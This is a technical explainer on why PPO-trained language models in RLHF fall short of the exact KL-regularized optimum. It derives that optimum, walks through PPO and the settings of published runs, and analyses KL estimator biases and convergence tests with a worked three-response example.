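# Why PPO-trained language models stop short of the KL-regularized optimum

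## The KL-regularized objective, its exact solution and the PPO training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers collect comparisons between answers, fit a second model that predicts which answer people prefer, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with that predictor. The standard objective is this score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it has a known exact solution. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that dominated early large-scale RLHF, moves towards that solution in small steps, and a run can end well before reaching it.

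Whether training reaches the optimum affects how to interpret a finished model that still writes much like the one it started from. If the KL penalty balances the reward, the resemblance is a property of the objective, and more training won't change it. But if the optimizer ran out of steps before reaching that balance, a longer run or a better optimizer could reduce the resemblance.

### Policy, reward model and reference policy

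A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, π is called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Many RLHF methods treat the entire response as one action that earns one reward. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) identifies this setting as a contextual bandit.

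The reward model r(x,y) scores a response y to a prompt x with a single number. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found it hard to get consistent absolute scores from people, so had them pick the best of four responses instead. The usual statistical model for pairs of responses is Bradley–Terry, in which the probability that people prefer response a to response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function. This probability depends only on the difference between rewards, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of r. Developers may also rescale r. For example, Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's own samples. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, a program that returns 1 or 0 can replace the reward model.

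The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of a starting model. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the instruction-tuned model as the most common choice; Ziegler and colleagues mostly used a version of GPT-2 that had learned only to predict text. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from it:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

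The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is the average log-probability ratio over responses sampled from the trained policy, so at 5 nats a typical response is about e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping its arguments changes its value. For text, it adds up over tokens, so a 500-token answer averaging 0.01 nats per token has a total of 5 nats.

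### The objective and why it has a penalty

The KL-regularized objective subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the average reward:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The objective averages the reward over prompts and the policy's own responses, and averages the KL penalty over the same prompts. It subtracts β units of reward for each nat of KL divergence. The effect of β therefore depends on the scale of the reward, and doubling every reward changes the best policy in the same way as halving β.

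Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy's output varied, and it holds the policy in the region where the reward model's predictions are valid. In their style tasks it was also part of the task, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, the policy that maximizes average reward puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or spreads it over several texts that tie for first place. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration. A chatbot with only one answer per prompt is undesirable even if that answer is good, so the unpenalized optimum is a poor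 yardstick for how far training should go, and the penalized optimum is the natural candidate.

### Deriving the optimum

Fix a prompt and drop it from the notation. Both terms of J are averages under π, so they combine into one sum:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

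This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the terms in the denominator do not add up to 1, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Call their total Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the sum gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π at all. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. Hence π* is the one and only maximizer, its score is J(π*) = β log Z, and for any other policy

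J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*)

*GIST* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing training data, states the maximizer and this identity in one proposition, which holds for any policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference. The identity gives the objective gap, which measures how far a policy falls short of the optimum. For a whole training set, the gap is averaged over prompts.

In the exact solution, each extra β of reward multiplies a response's odds against other responses by e ≈ 2.72, starting from its odds under the reference policy. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the solution, because the same factor appears in the numerator and in Z. It therefore doesn't matter that comparisons leave this constant undetermined.

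The formula for the optimum does not by itself provide a usable model, because Z sums over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 24-token continuations with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows roughly 10¹¹³ responses. Working token by token does not help much. Huang and colleagues write the optimum's next-token probability as the reference probability times Z(sa)/Z(s), where s is the text so far, a is the candidate token, and Z(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's possible completions of s. Choosing even one token correctly therefore requires knowing how the rest of the response is likely to turn out, which training has to approximate from samples.

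Korbak and colleagues note that the optimum may lie outside the set of distributions that a given network can represent, so some gap could remain even after perfect training. The identity measures the total shortfall but not how much of it is due to the network and how much to the optimizer.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. They introduce a binary variable for whether a text is "optimal" and let exp(r) be the probability that it is, which requires rewards of zero or below and β = 1. If r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then π* is exactly the starting model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Maximizing J becomes variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a posterior that can't be computed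 directly with a more manageable distribution. J is the lower bound that the technique maximizes, and the gap in that bound is KL(π‖π*). This interpretation separates the choice of target distribution from how well the policy approximates it, which the phrase "maximizing reward" conflates. A bad reward model produces a bad target, whereas a policy that stops short of π* is a failure of approximation, which can occur whether the reward model is good or bad.

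When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum is close to the reference policy conditioned on answering correctly. For example, if β = 0.1 and the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimum solves it 99.6% of the time and chooses among correct solutions in the same proportions as the reference. Its KL divergence from the reference is about 4.6 nats, close to the log 100 that exact conditioning on an event of probability 1% would give.

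Korbak and colleagues list some limits of this reading. It offers little guidance on settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference throughout RLHF training, a regularity that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. The posterior describes only where training would end, not the path it takes.

### Two distances and a gap

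Discussions of RLHF often slide between three quantities. KL(π‖π_ref) is the distance from the reference policy, the number that appears in the penalty. KL(π‖π*) is the distance from the optimum. The objective gap, β KL(π‖π*), is what that second distance costs in units of reward. ("Distance" is loose usage, since KL divergence is not symmetric.)

In a toy case with three possible responses, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 0.5. The factors exp(r/β) are 1, 7.39 and 54.6. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.900, 0.665 and 0.546, which sum to Z = 2.111, and dividing by Z gives an optimum of about (0.426, 0.315, 0.259). The best response rises from 1% to about 26%, but the worst response is still the most common. At the reference policy the penalty is zero, so J is the mean reward, 0.09 + 0.02 =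 0.11. At the optimum J is 0.5 × log 2.111 ≈ 0.374, so the gap at the start of training is 0.264. Calculating KL(π_ref‖π*) directly gives 0.527 nats, and multiplying by β gives the same gap, consistent with the identity.

Three more policies, made up for comparison, show how the quantities come apart:

| Policy | Probabilities | Mean reward | KL from reference | KL to optimum | J | Objective gap |
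|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.527 | 0.110 | 0.264 |
| Partly trained | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.214 | 0.161 | 0.293 | 0.081 |
| Optimum | 0.426, 0.315, 0.259 | 0.832 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.374 | 0 |
| Off course | 0.35, 0.64, 0.01 | 0.660 | 0.925 | 0.352 | 0.198 | 0.176 |
| Collapsed | 0, 0, 1 | 2.000 | 4.605 | 1.352 | −0.303 | 0.676 |

The partly trained policy has covered less than a quarter of the optimum's KL from the reference, yet it has closed about 70% of the objective gap, because early movement adds a lot of reward for little KL. The off-course policy is almost exactly as far from the reference as the optimum is, but two thirds of the original gap remains because it moved its probability to the second-best response and left the probability of the best one unchanged. The KL in a training log is therefore not enough on its own to distinguish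 these situations. The collapsed policy earns the highest possible reward but moves so far from the reference that it scores worse on J than the untrained policy.

The direction of KL(π‖π*) also matters, because it averages over the trained policy's responses and so leaves out any that the policy never produces. A policy that matched the optimum's proportions on the first two responses but never gave the third, which is the best, would have a gap of 0.150, smaller than that of the off-course policy. Leaving out responses that hold a share m of the optimum's probability adds β log(1/(1 − m)) to the objective gap, or about βm for small m, so the gap can be small even when the policy never produces a rare, good response.

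The reward shortfall at a given KL divergence from the optimum also depends on β. At β = 0.03, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summarizing Reddit posts, a policy 10 nats from its optimum would be only 0.3 units of reward short, where one unit is the standard deviation of reward under the starting model. Whether such a policy counts as "far from the optimum" depends on whether the distance is measured in KL divergence or in reward.

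### One iteration of PPO

Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a general reinforcement learning method, with experiments in continuous control. The algorithm has two nested loops. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes each iteration as collecting a dataset with the current policy, estimating advantages, and passing both to an inner optimization loop. For a language model, one iteration goes as follows.

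The current policy, called π_old in this role, writes responses to a batch of prompts. These responses are the rollout batch. The program stores the probability that π_old gave to each token, and the reward model scores each finished response.

Next comes the penalty. Computing the exact divergence would again need a sum over all responses, so the program uses the tokens it has. For each token it takes log π_old − log π_ref, multiplies by β and subtracts the result from that token's reward. The reward model's score arrives at the last token only. Added up over a response, this gives the penalized reward

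R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log [ π_old(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

whose average is J(π_old). For a single response the "penalty" can be negative, in other words a bonus. In the toy case, the partly trained policy gives the first response with probability 0.70 where the reference gives it 0.90, so that response collects 0.126 on top of its reward of 0. The second response nets 0.601, and the third nets 0.849 after paying 1.151 for having become ten times as likely. Weighted by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, these come to 0.293, which is the J in the table.

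Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO without the value model described below, usually adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of the reward. It also divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, but doesn't divide the penalty. The effective KL coefficient is therefore β times that standard deviation, and this product replaces the nominal β in the formula for π*.

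PPO then asks how much better each token turned out than expected. This difference is the advantage. A value model, typically a further copy of the language model with a numerical output, predicts at every token the penalized reward still to come. Write V_t for that prediction and R_t for the penalized reward at token t. The one-step surprise is δ_t = R_t + V_{t+1} − V_t, and generalized advantage estimation, the customary method, adds up the surprises from token t onwards with fading weights:

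A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

Setting λ = 0 makes the estimate rely entirely on the value model's next prediction, so it is steady but biased, while λ = 1 uses the rewards that actually followed, which makes it noisier. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

Each response's advantage is its penalized reward minus the mean, which is 0.293 for the partly trained toy policy. The three advantages are −0.167, +0.308 and +0.556, so the update lowers the first response's probability and raises the other two. At the optimum, every response has the same penalized reward, β log Z, whatever its raw score, so every advantage is zero and the update leaves the policy unchanged.

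With advantages in hand, the inner loop changes the network's parameters θ. The probability ratio of token a_t, given the preceding text s_t, is

ρ_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t)

and PPO takes gradient steps to increase the clipped surrogate objective

L(θ) = E_t [ min( ρ_t(θ) A_t , clip(ρ_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) ]

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearer endpoint, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. The ratio is 1 at the first gradient step, because π_θ and π_old are still the same, and it changes as π_θ is updated. Roughly, clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond the interval. The value model is trained on the same batch. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice, while Ziegler and colleagues made four passes (inner epochs) over each batch.

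The program then discards the batch, because its responses came from π_old and resemble the model's current output less as π_θ moves further away. The updated policy becomes the new π_old and writes new responses, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. No step in the cycle computes π* or the policy's distance from it. Liu and colleagues describe the KL-regularized objective as defining the target and PPO as a practical algorithm for approximately solving it. Ziegler and colleagues had already found a gap between the trained policy and the optimum in 2019, in an experiment small enough for the optimum to be estimated.

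### The last policy and the reference policy

The two frozen policies, π_old and π_ref, are easy to confuse. Lambert's textbook warns about this in a note to its PPO code, since people sometimes call π_old a "reference" too. π_old is the policy at the start of the current iteration. It is a few gradient steps old, and the next iteration replaces it. π_ref dates from before the run and normally stays fixed throughout. Training code may report a KL divergence for each. The "approximate KL" in Lambert's PPO example compares the updated policy with π_old, so it does not measure how far the model has moved since training began.

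Lambert calls the combination double regularization. PPO limits the size of each step, and the penalty grows with the policy's total distance from π_ref. Suppose that a single iteration could multiply the probability of the third toy response by at most 1.2. Getting from 0.01 to the optimum's 0.259 would take at least 18 iterations, and nothing in the step limit would stop the policy at 0.259 rather than at 0.5 or 0.9. The step limit is measured from π_old, so it resets with every batch. It restricts how fast the policy moves, and in a short run that may well determine where the policy ends up. The penalty against π_ref is part of J, so it determines where π* lies, regardless of how many iterations the run lasts.

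## Penalties, training budgets and stopping rules in published runs

The optimum depends on the KL coefficient β, and how far a policy moves toward it depends on the length of the run and the stopping rule. The table below lists these settings for five RLHF projects from 2019 to 2023, all of which used PPO and included the KL penalty in the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues published the earliest of these runs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes larger models trained to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) presents InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) covers chat assistants of up to 52 billion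 parameters, and Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) covers chat models of 7 to 70 billion.

| Run | β | Clip range ε | Inner epochs | Rollout batch | Budget | End of run or choice of checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 0.1 and 0.03 for summaries; adjusted during training for style tasks | | 4 | 512 for summaries; 1,024 for style tasks | 2 million responses | Fixed budget |
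| Stiennon and colleagues | 0.05 | | 4 | 512 (1.3B model); 256 (6.7B) | 1 million responses | Fixed budget |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 | 512 | 256,000 responses | Highest human quality rating |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1, 2 or 4, depending on the experiment | | | |
| *Llama 2* | 0.01 (7B, 13B); 0.005 (34B, 70B) | 0.2 | 1 | 512 | 200–400 iterations | Early stopping by evaluation on held-out prompts |

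A blank cell means that the paper's description of training gives no value. For example, Ziegler and colleagues left the clip range at their software's default.

InstructGPT used 500 rollout batches and Llama 2 used 200 to 400, far fewer than the roughly 2,000 to 3,900 used in the two earliest projects, from 2019 and 2020. The compute required is a likely reason. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune the 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. For the largest Llama 2 model, one iteration took about 330 seconds, so 400 iterations would take about 37 hours.

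InstructGPT also trained on only about eight responses per prompt (256,000 responses from about 31,000 prompts). The optimum π* is a separate distribution for every prompt, so most of what the policy learned about any one prompt had to come from responses to other prompts.

### What the coefficients imply

Stiennon, Ouyang, Bai and their colleagues all kept the reward on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a difference in reward is the log odds that people prefer one response to the other. If the reward model predicts that people will prefer one of two responses only 52% of the time, the rewards differ by log(0.52/0.48) ≈ 0.08. The optimal policy's odds of producing that response rather than the other are then exp(0.08/β) times the reference policy's odds. That factor is about 5 at Stiennon's β of 0.05, about 55 at Ouyang's 0.02 and about 6 × 10³⁴ at Bai's 0.001. At Bai's β, the optimal policy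 would therefore almost always choose the preferred response over the other, unless the other was many orders of magnitude more likely under the reference policy.

The scale is different for *Llama 2* because Meta whitened the scores, which normally means giving them a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With β = 0.01, the optimum multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰ for each standard deviation of reward. The reference policy still matters at such values of β, since an incoherent text can easily be hundreds of nats less probable than a fluent one. But among fluent answers these optima are sharply concentrated, so a model that still gives varied answers to a prompt has probably not reached one.

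Bai and colleagues wrote that their KL penalty probably had a very minor effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The KL divergence from the reference was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1. When two responses differ in reward by 0.1, people would choose the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time.

By a rough calculation, such a policy was far from balancing reward against penalty. Suppose it gained 2 units of reward over its first 100 nats, in proportion to the square root of the divergence, as Bai and colleagues reported. The next nat would then add about 0.01 units of reward, ten times the penalty of 0.001. The 2 units are an assumption, but reward and penalty would balance at 100 nats only if the total gain had been as small as 0.2. Something other than the penalty must have kept most of these policies within that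 range.

For the main InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective, the log-probability of pretraining text with a weight of 27.8, because PPO alone had made the models worse on public language benchmarks. The maximizer of this combined objective is not π*, so the formula for π* gives the exact optimum only for their plain PPO models.

They also tried to repair the benchmark losses with the KL penalty alone, using the pretrained GPT model as the reference and a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. Even at β = 2, a hundred times their default, the losses remained, while the reward on validation prompts dropped significantly. They concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical. The choice of prompts may partly explain the result, since the penalty measured divergence only on customers' prompts, which look little like the benchmarks. Also, if these runs started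 from the usual fine-tuned model, the policy began some distance from its reference, and the runs may have been too short to bring it back.

### Fixed budgets and learning rates

A fixed training budget will bring a policy to the optimum if it is large enough, but stopping when the budget runs out involves no check that the policy has reached it. In the small experiment where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum, their usual 2 million responses were too few to reach it.

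Ouyang and colleagues tried training the 1.3-billion-parameter model for longer and found no benefit beyond 256,000 episodes. When they doubled the budget, scores on two reading benchmarks fell slightly below those of GPT-3. They left open whether more prompts or larger models would change this result. These findings are about usefulness, and J could have kept rising throughout the extra training.

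The learning-rate schedule can effectively end a run before the training budget is used up. In one set of experiments, Bai and colleagues halved the learning rate after every 100,000 samples. If the halving continues, a run of any length is equivalent to at most 200,000 samples at the initial rate (100,000 + 50,000 + 25,000 + ...). Stiennon and colleagues used a linear decay, and if it runs to zero, their million episodes are equivalent to half a million at the initial rate. Under such schedules, a reward curve may flatten only because the steps have become tiny.

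Larger update steps can't easily make up for a short training budget, because they can make training unstable. In the InstructGPT experiments without pretraining data, every run with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. Bai and colleagues stopped some runs early because training had become unstable.

### KL thresholds and adaptive control

Another possible rule ends training when the KL divergence from π_ref reaches a set value. None of the five projects lists such a threshold among its settings. KL thresholds in PPO code often apply to the divergence from π_old instead, and crossing one ends only the updates on the current batch, after which the run continues with new samples. A threshold on the divergence from π_ref would limit how much the policy changes, but it would not ensure that the policy is close to the optimum. In the toy case from the previous section, the off-course policy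 and the optimum have almost the same divergence from π_ref, so the threshold would barely distinguish them.

For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues let the program adjust β to hold a chosen divergence from the reference. They set the target at 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. After each iteration the controller compares the measured divergence with the target:

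e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target , −0.2 , 0.2 )

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

β rises if the policy has moved too far and falls if it has not moved far enough. β changes by at most 2% per iteration, so it needs about 35 iterations to double or halve.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (Ziegler et al., 2019) introduced a controller that adjusts β to target a chosen KL divergence from the reference, because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. This spread is indirect evidence that some runs had not reached the optimum. A given reward function and β have exactly one optimum, so runs that had all reached it would have ended at the same divergence. Where each run trained its own reward model, part of the spread may come from differences between the rewards.

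Adaptive control is meant to maximize reward without exceeding the KL target, which is a slightly different problem. The solution has the same form as π*, with β set so that its divergence equals the target. But the controller reacts only to the divergence. If the target in the toy case were the optimum's 0.917 nats, the controller would raise β by less than 0.1% per iteration for the off-course policy at 0.925 nats, even though that policy is still far from the optimum.

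The controller also compensates for a slow optimizer. While the policy's KL is well below the target, β falls by 2% per iteration, which leaves about 13% of its initial value after 100 iterations. The final β therefore depends partly on how fast the optimizer moved the policy, so it doesn't show how heavily the designers meant to penalize each nat of KL.

### Choosing by evaluation

Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO with a range of learning rates, had people rate the outputs on a seven-point scale, and kept the checkpoints with the highest ratings. For *Llama 2*, Meta decided when to stop by evaluating the model on held-out prompts. To choose between variants in each round of RLHF, its researchers first used scores from their latest reward models, and later confirmed major versions with human evaluators. They also scored the models with a more general reward model, trained on open datasets, in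 case their own had drifted from human preferences, though they had not seen this happen.

These methods are meant to produce good answers, and the objective J is only a proxy for answer quality. If people like the policy best halfway to π*, the rule correctly stops training there.

Evaluation also influenced the choice of β. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier reward model at a range of β values, and found that people's preference for the summaries first rose and then fell as optimization went further. Because such comparisons test each β together with a training budget, the published value is not a separate decision about where the model should end up. A β of 0.02 worked well for a policy trained for 256,000 episodes, but a policy trained to convergence might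 have needed a larger one.

Policies can also score equally well on the objective but differ in quality. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) call PPO's handling of the KL constraint ad hoc. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, they trained models with an alternative that estimates the value of each possible next token. On summarization and single-turn dialogue, it matched PPO at optimizing the RLHF objective, but language-model judges consistently preferred its answers. A team that picked checkpoints by J alone would have had no reason to favour either method.

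None of the five projects describes a test for whether a policy has reached π*. One is possible in principle, because at the optimum every response to a prompt has the same penalized reward, R. A program could sample several responses to one prompt and check whether the spread of R shrinks. The partly trained toy policy, with values from 0.126 to 0.849, would clearly fail. The collapsed policy would wrongly pass, because it only ever gives one response. The test can show that a policy has not reached π*, but passing it proves little about responses the policy no longer produces.

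### Training in several stages

More recent models often go through several rounds of training, which makes the optimum of the whole process harder to define. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of models, describes a general move towards multiple rounds, algorithms and objectives, and notes that most successful models come with limited information about data, code and recipes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such sequence for a reasoning model. Its developers fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next, they used rejection sampling (generating many answers and keeping the good ones) to build data for another round of supervised fine-tuning, and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

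A penalty in the last stage controls only the distance from that stage's reference policy. If a stage reaches its optimum, and the next stage uses the result as its reference with the same reward and β, the second optimum is π_ref exp(2r/β), normalized. A single stage starting from π_ref with half the β would have the same optimum. After k such stages, the effective coefficient is β/k. In the toy case, one reference reset moves the optimum from (0.426, 0.315, 0.259) to about (0.025, 0.138, 0.837).

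Real pipelines don't follow this formula, because the rewards change and supervised fine-tuning takes place between stages. Still, a coefficient that looks strict within one stage can let the policy move far over all of them. Bai and colleagues avoided this accumulation in their iterated scheme by gathering new comparisons with their latest policy, training a new reward model, and then training a new policy rather than continuing with the old one.

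### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

In the cases so far, the program has optimized the stated objective. It can also optimize a different one, and then even a run that converges fully will end at a policy other than π*.

One problem is the choice of KL estimator. The basic estimate from sampled tokens is the log ratio u = log(π/π_ref), which is right on average but noisy, and can be negative. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports that AlpacaFarm, a widely used RLHF codebase, replaces negative values with zero, which reduces the noise but biases the estimate upwards.

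The placement of the estimate matters as well. Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, which is

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ u ∇log π(y) ]

where the average is over the policy's own responses. There would be a further term, E[∇log π(y)], but it is always zero because the probabilities must keep adding up to 1. When u is part of the reward, the program treats it as a fixed number and multiplies it by ∇log π(y), as it does with any other reward. The average is then exactly the gradient above.

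When the estimate is a separate term in the loss, the program differentiates only the estimate and leaves out how changing the policy changes which responses it would sample. The derivative of u is ∇log π(y), whose average is zero. On the first gradient step after sampling, a penalty coded this way therefore adds noise but has no average effect.

By contrast, half the squared log ratio, u²/2, gives a wrong value for the KL divergence but the correct derivative, u ∇log π(y). GRPO usually uses a third estimate, π_ref/π − 1 + u, which is never negative and averages exactly to KL(π‖π_ref). Its derivative, however, averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with its arguments swapped.

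The toy case shows how much this can matter. The table gives each estimate's average at the partly trained policy, where the true divergence is 0.214, and the policy that training would approach given unlimited steps, exact averages and fresh samples for every step:

| How the penalty enters | Estimated KL | Policy at convergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| u in the reward | 0.214 | 0.426, 0.315, 0.259 | 0.374 |
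| u in the reward, negative values set to zero | 0.390 | 0, 0.549, 0.451 | 0.096 |
| u in the loss | 0.214 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.303 |
| u²/2 in the loss | 0.351 | 0.426, 0.315, 0.259 | 0.374 |
| π_ref/π − 1 + u in the loss | 0.214 | 0.224, 0.045, 0.731 | 0.109 |

With the GRPO estimate, the policy at convergence is βπ_ref/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It gives the best response 73% of the time instead of 26%, and its J is no higher than the untrained policy's 0.110. The swapped divergence mainly penalizes a policy for rarely giving responses that the reference would give, and adds only a small penalty for concentrating probability on a response that is rare under the reference.

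Setting negative penalty values to zero overestimates the penalty, yet it can leave the policy further from the reference than the correct penalty does. The first response has the lowest reward, and it stays at 43% in the true optimum only because it gets a bonus for having become less common than under the reference. Without that bonus, its probability falls to zero.

Each toy response is a single action. In longer texts, a penalty in the loss introduces another error if it is applied token by token, as it usually is. An early token may lead to passages where the policy diverges far from the reference. A penalty in the reward counts that later divergence against the early token, because advantages include later rewards. A token-by-token loss term, even u²/2, counts only the divergence at the token itself.

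According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), early RLHF work varied the strength of the penalty, but no one systematically studied how the choice of estimator affects the trained model. It credits Tang and Munos (2025) with a theoretical analysis that identified biases in several configurations used for language models.

All five projects in the first table put the penalty in the reward, so the swapped gradient does not affect them. In runs that use the GRPO estimate, the error depends on how far training goes. Close to the reference, the two directions of the KL divergence are almost equal, and so are their gradients. At the partly trained toy policy, the two divergences are already 0.214 and 0.131 nats, and the difference tends to grow as the policy moves away from the reference. The wrong gradient may therefore have little effect on a short run, but a run long enough to converge will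 settle at the wrong optimum.

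## How far trained policies are from the optimum

A team can test whether a finished policy has reached π* by checking whether J was still rising when training ended, by comparing the policy's probabilities with the rewards, or by estimating the normalizing constant Z and calculating the distance. Checking J takes almost no extra work. Estimating Z is so hard for ordinary RLHF rewards that the best measurements of that distance come from models far smaller than any chat assistant.

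### Is the objective still rising?

If further training raises a policy's J, the policy had not yet reached π*, the only maximizer of J. PPO programs already compute the estimate of J needed for this test, which is the average penalized reward of a rollout batch.

A flat curve is weaker evidence that a policy has reached the optimum, because the curve can also flatten when the learning rate decays or when the policy no longer produces the responses it would need to learn from. The collapsed toy policy always gives the third response, so every advantage is zero and J stays at −0.303, although the optimum scores 0.374.

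J also flattens before the policy reaches the optimum. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) starts from the identity that the gap in J equals β KL(π‖π*), and shows that near the optimum this gap depends on the square of the error in the network's parameters. Halving the error removes about three quarters of the gap, so late progress is hard to see on a noisy curve. When β is small, the policy can still be far from π* in KL. A remaining gap of 0.05 units of reward is easy to miss, but at β = 0.001 it amounts to 50 nats.

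In runs that adjust β, J can rise while the policy stays the same. For the partly trained toy policy, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises J from 0.293 to 0.314, so the test only works for these runs if J is recalculated with one fixed β.

Two algorithms that level off at the same J have not necessarily both reached the maximum. Brown and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model for 75,000 episodes with PPO and with another algorithm. The two scored similarly on J, but the judge preferred the other algorithm's answers to PPO's. If both policies had reached π*, they would have been identical, and the judge would have preferred each about half the time. At least one therefore probably fell short, though the evidence is thin, with only 32 prompts per task and wide confidence intervals.

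For exact optima, a smaller β always gives both a higher reward and a larger KL from the reference, so a plot of reward against KL should only go up. In the same experiments, Brown and colleagues varied β and got a plot that went up and down, which they attributed to statistical noise in training. Such noise suggests that the objective alone did not determine where the runs ended.

### Do the log ratios follow the rewards?

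Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimum gives

log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

For a single prompt, a plot of the log ratio against the reward is therefore a straight line with slope 1/β. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states the relation for pairs of responses, where Z cancels and the two log ratios must differ by the difference in reward divided by β. This is the same condition as the previous section's equal penalized rewards, but the slope also shows in which direction a policy departs from the optimum.

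In the toy case β is 0.5, so the slope should be 2 everywhere:

| Policy | Log ratios at rewards 0, 1, 2 | Slope from 0 to 1 | Slope from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly trained | −0.25, 0.80, 2.30 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Optimum | −0.75, 1.25, 3.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Off course | −0.94, 1.96, 0 | 2.91 | −1.96 |
| Converged with the GRPO estimate in the loss | −1.39, −0.70, 4.29 | 0.69 | 4.99 |

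The partly trained policy's slopes are too shallow, as expected for a run that stopped early. If its points had formed a straight line with slope 1, it would have been the exact optimum for β = 1, a penalty twice as strong as the stated one. The last row shows a run that fully converged, but on a penalty with the wrong gradient, and the test detects that error too.

The test requires several responses to each prompt, their rewards on the scale used in training, and their probabilities under both policies. It doesn't require Z, but each prompt has its own Z and therefore its own intercept, so pooling prompts can distort the slope. Suppose the toy example had a second prompt, identical to the first except that every reward is 5 units higher. The optimal policy has the same probabilities for both prompts, and the slope for each is exactly 2, but a line fitted to all six points has a slope of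 0.19, which would wrongly suggest that the policy had barely moved from the reference.

Some of the responses should come from the reference policy or another model, because the trained policy may have stopped producing good ones. With right-or-wrong rewards, the horizontal axis has only two values, so the plot can't test whether the relationship is linear. Instead, for each prompt, all correct answers should share one log ratio, all incorrect answers should share another, and the two should differ by 1/β.

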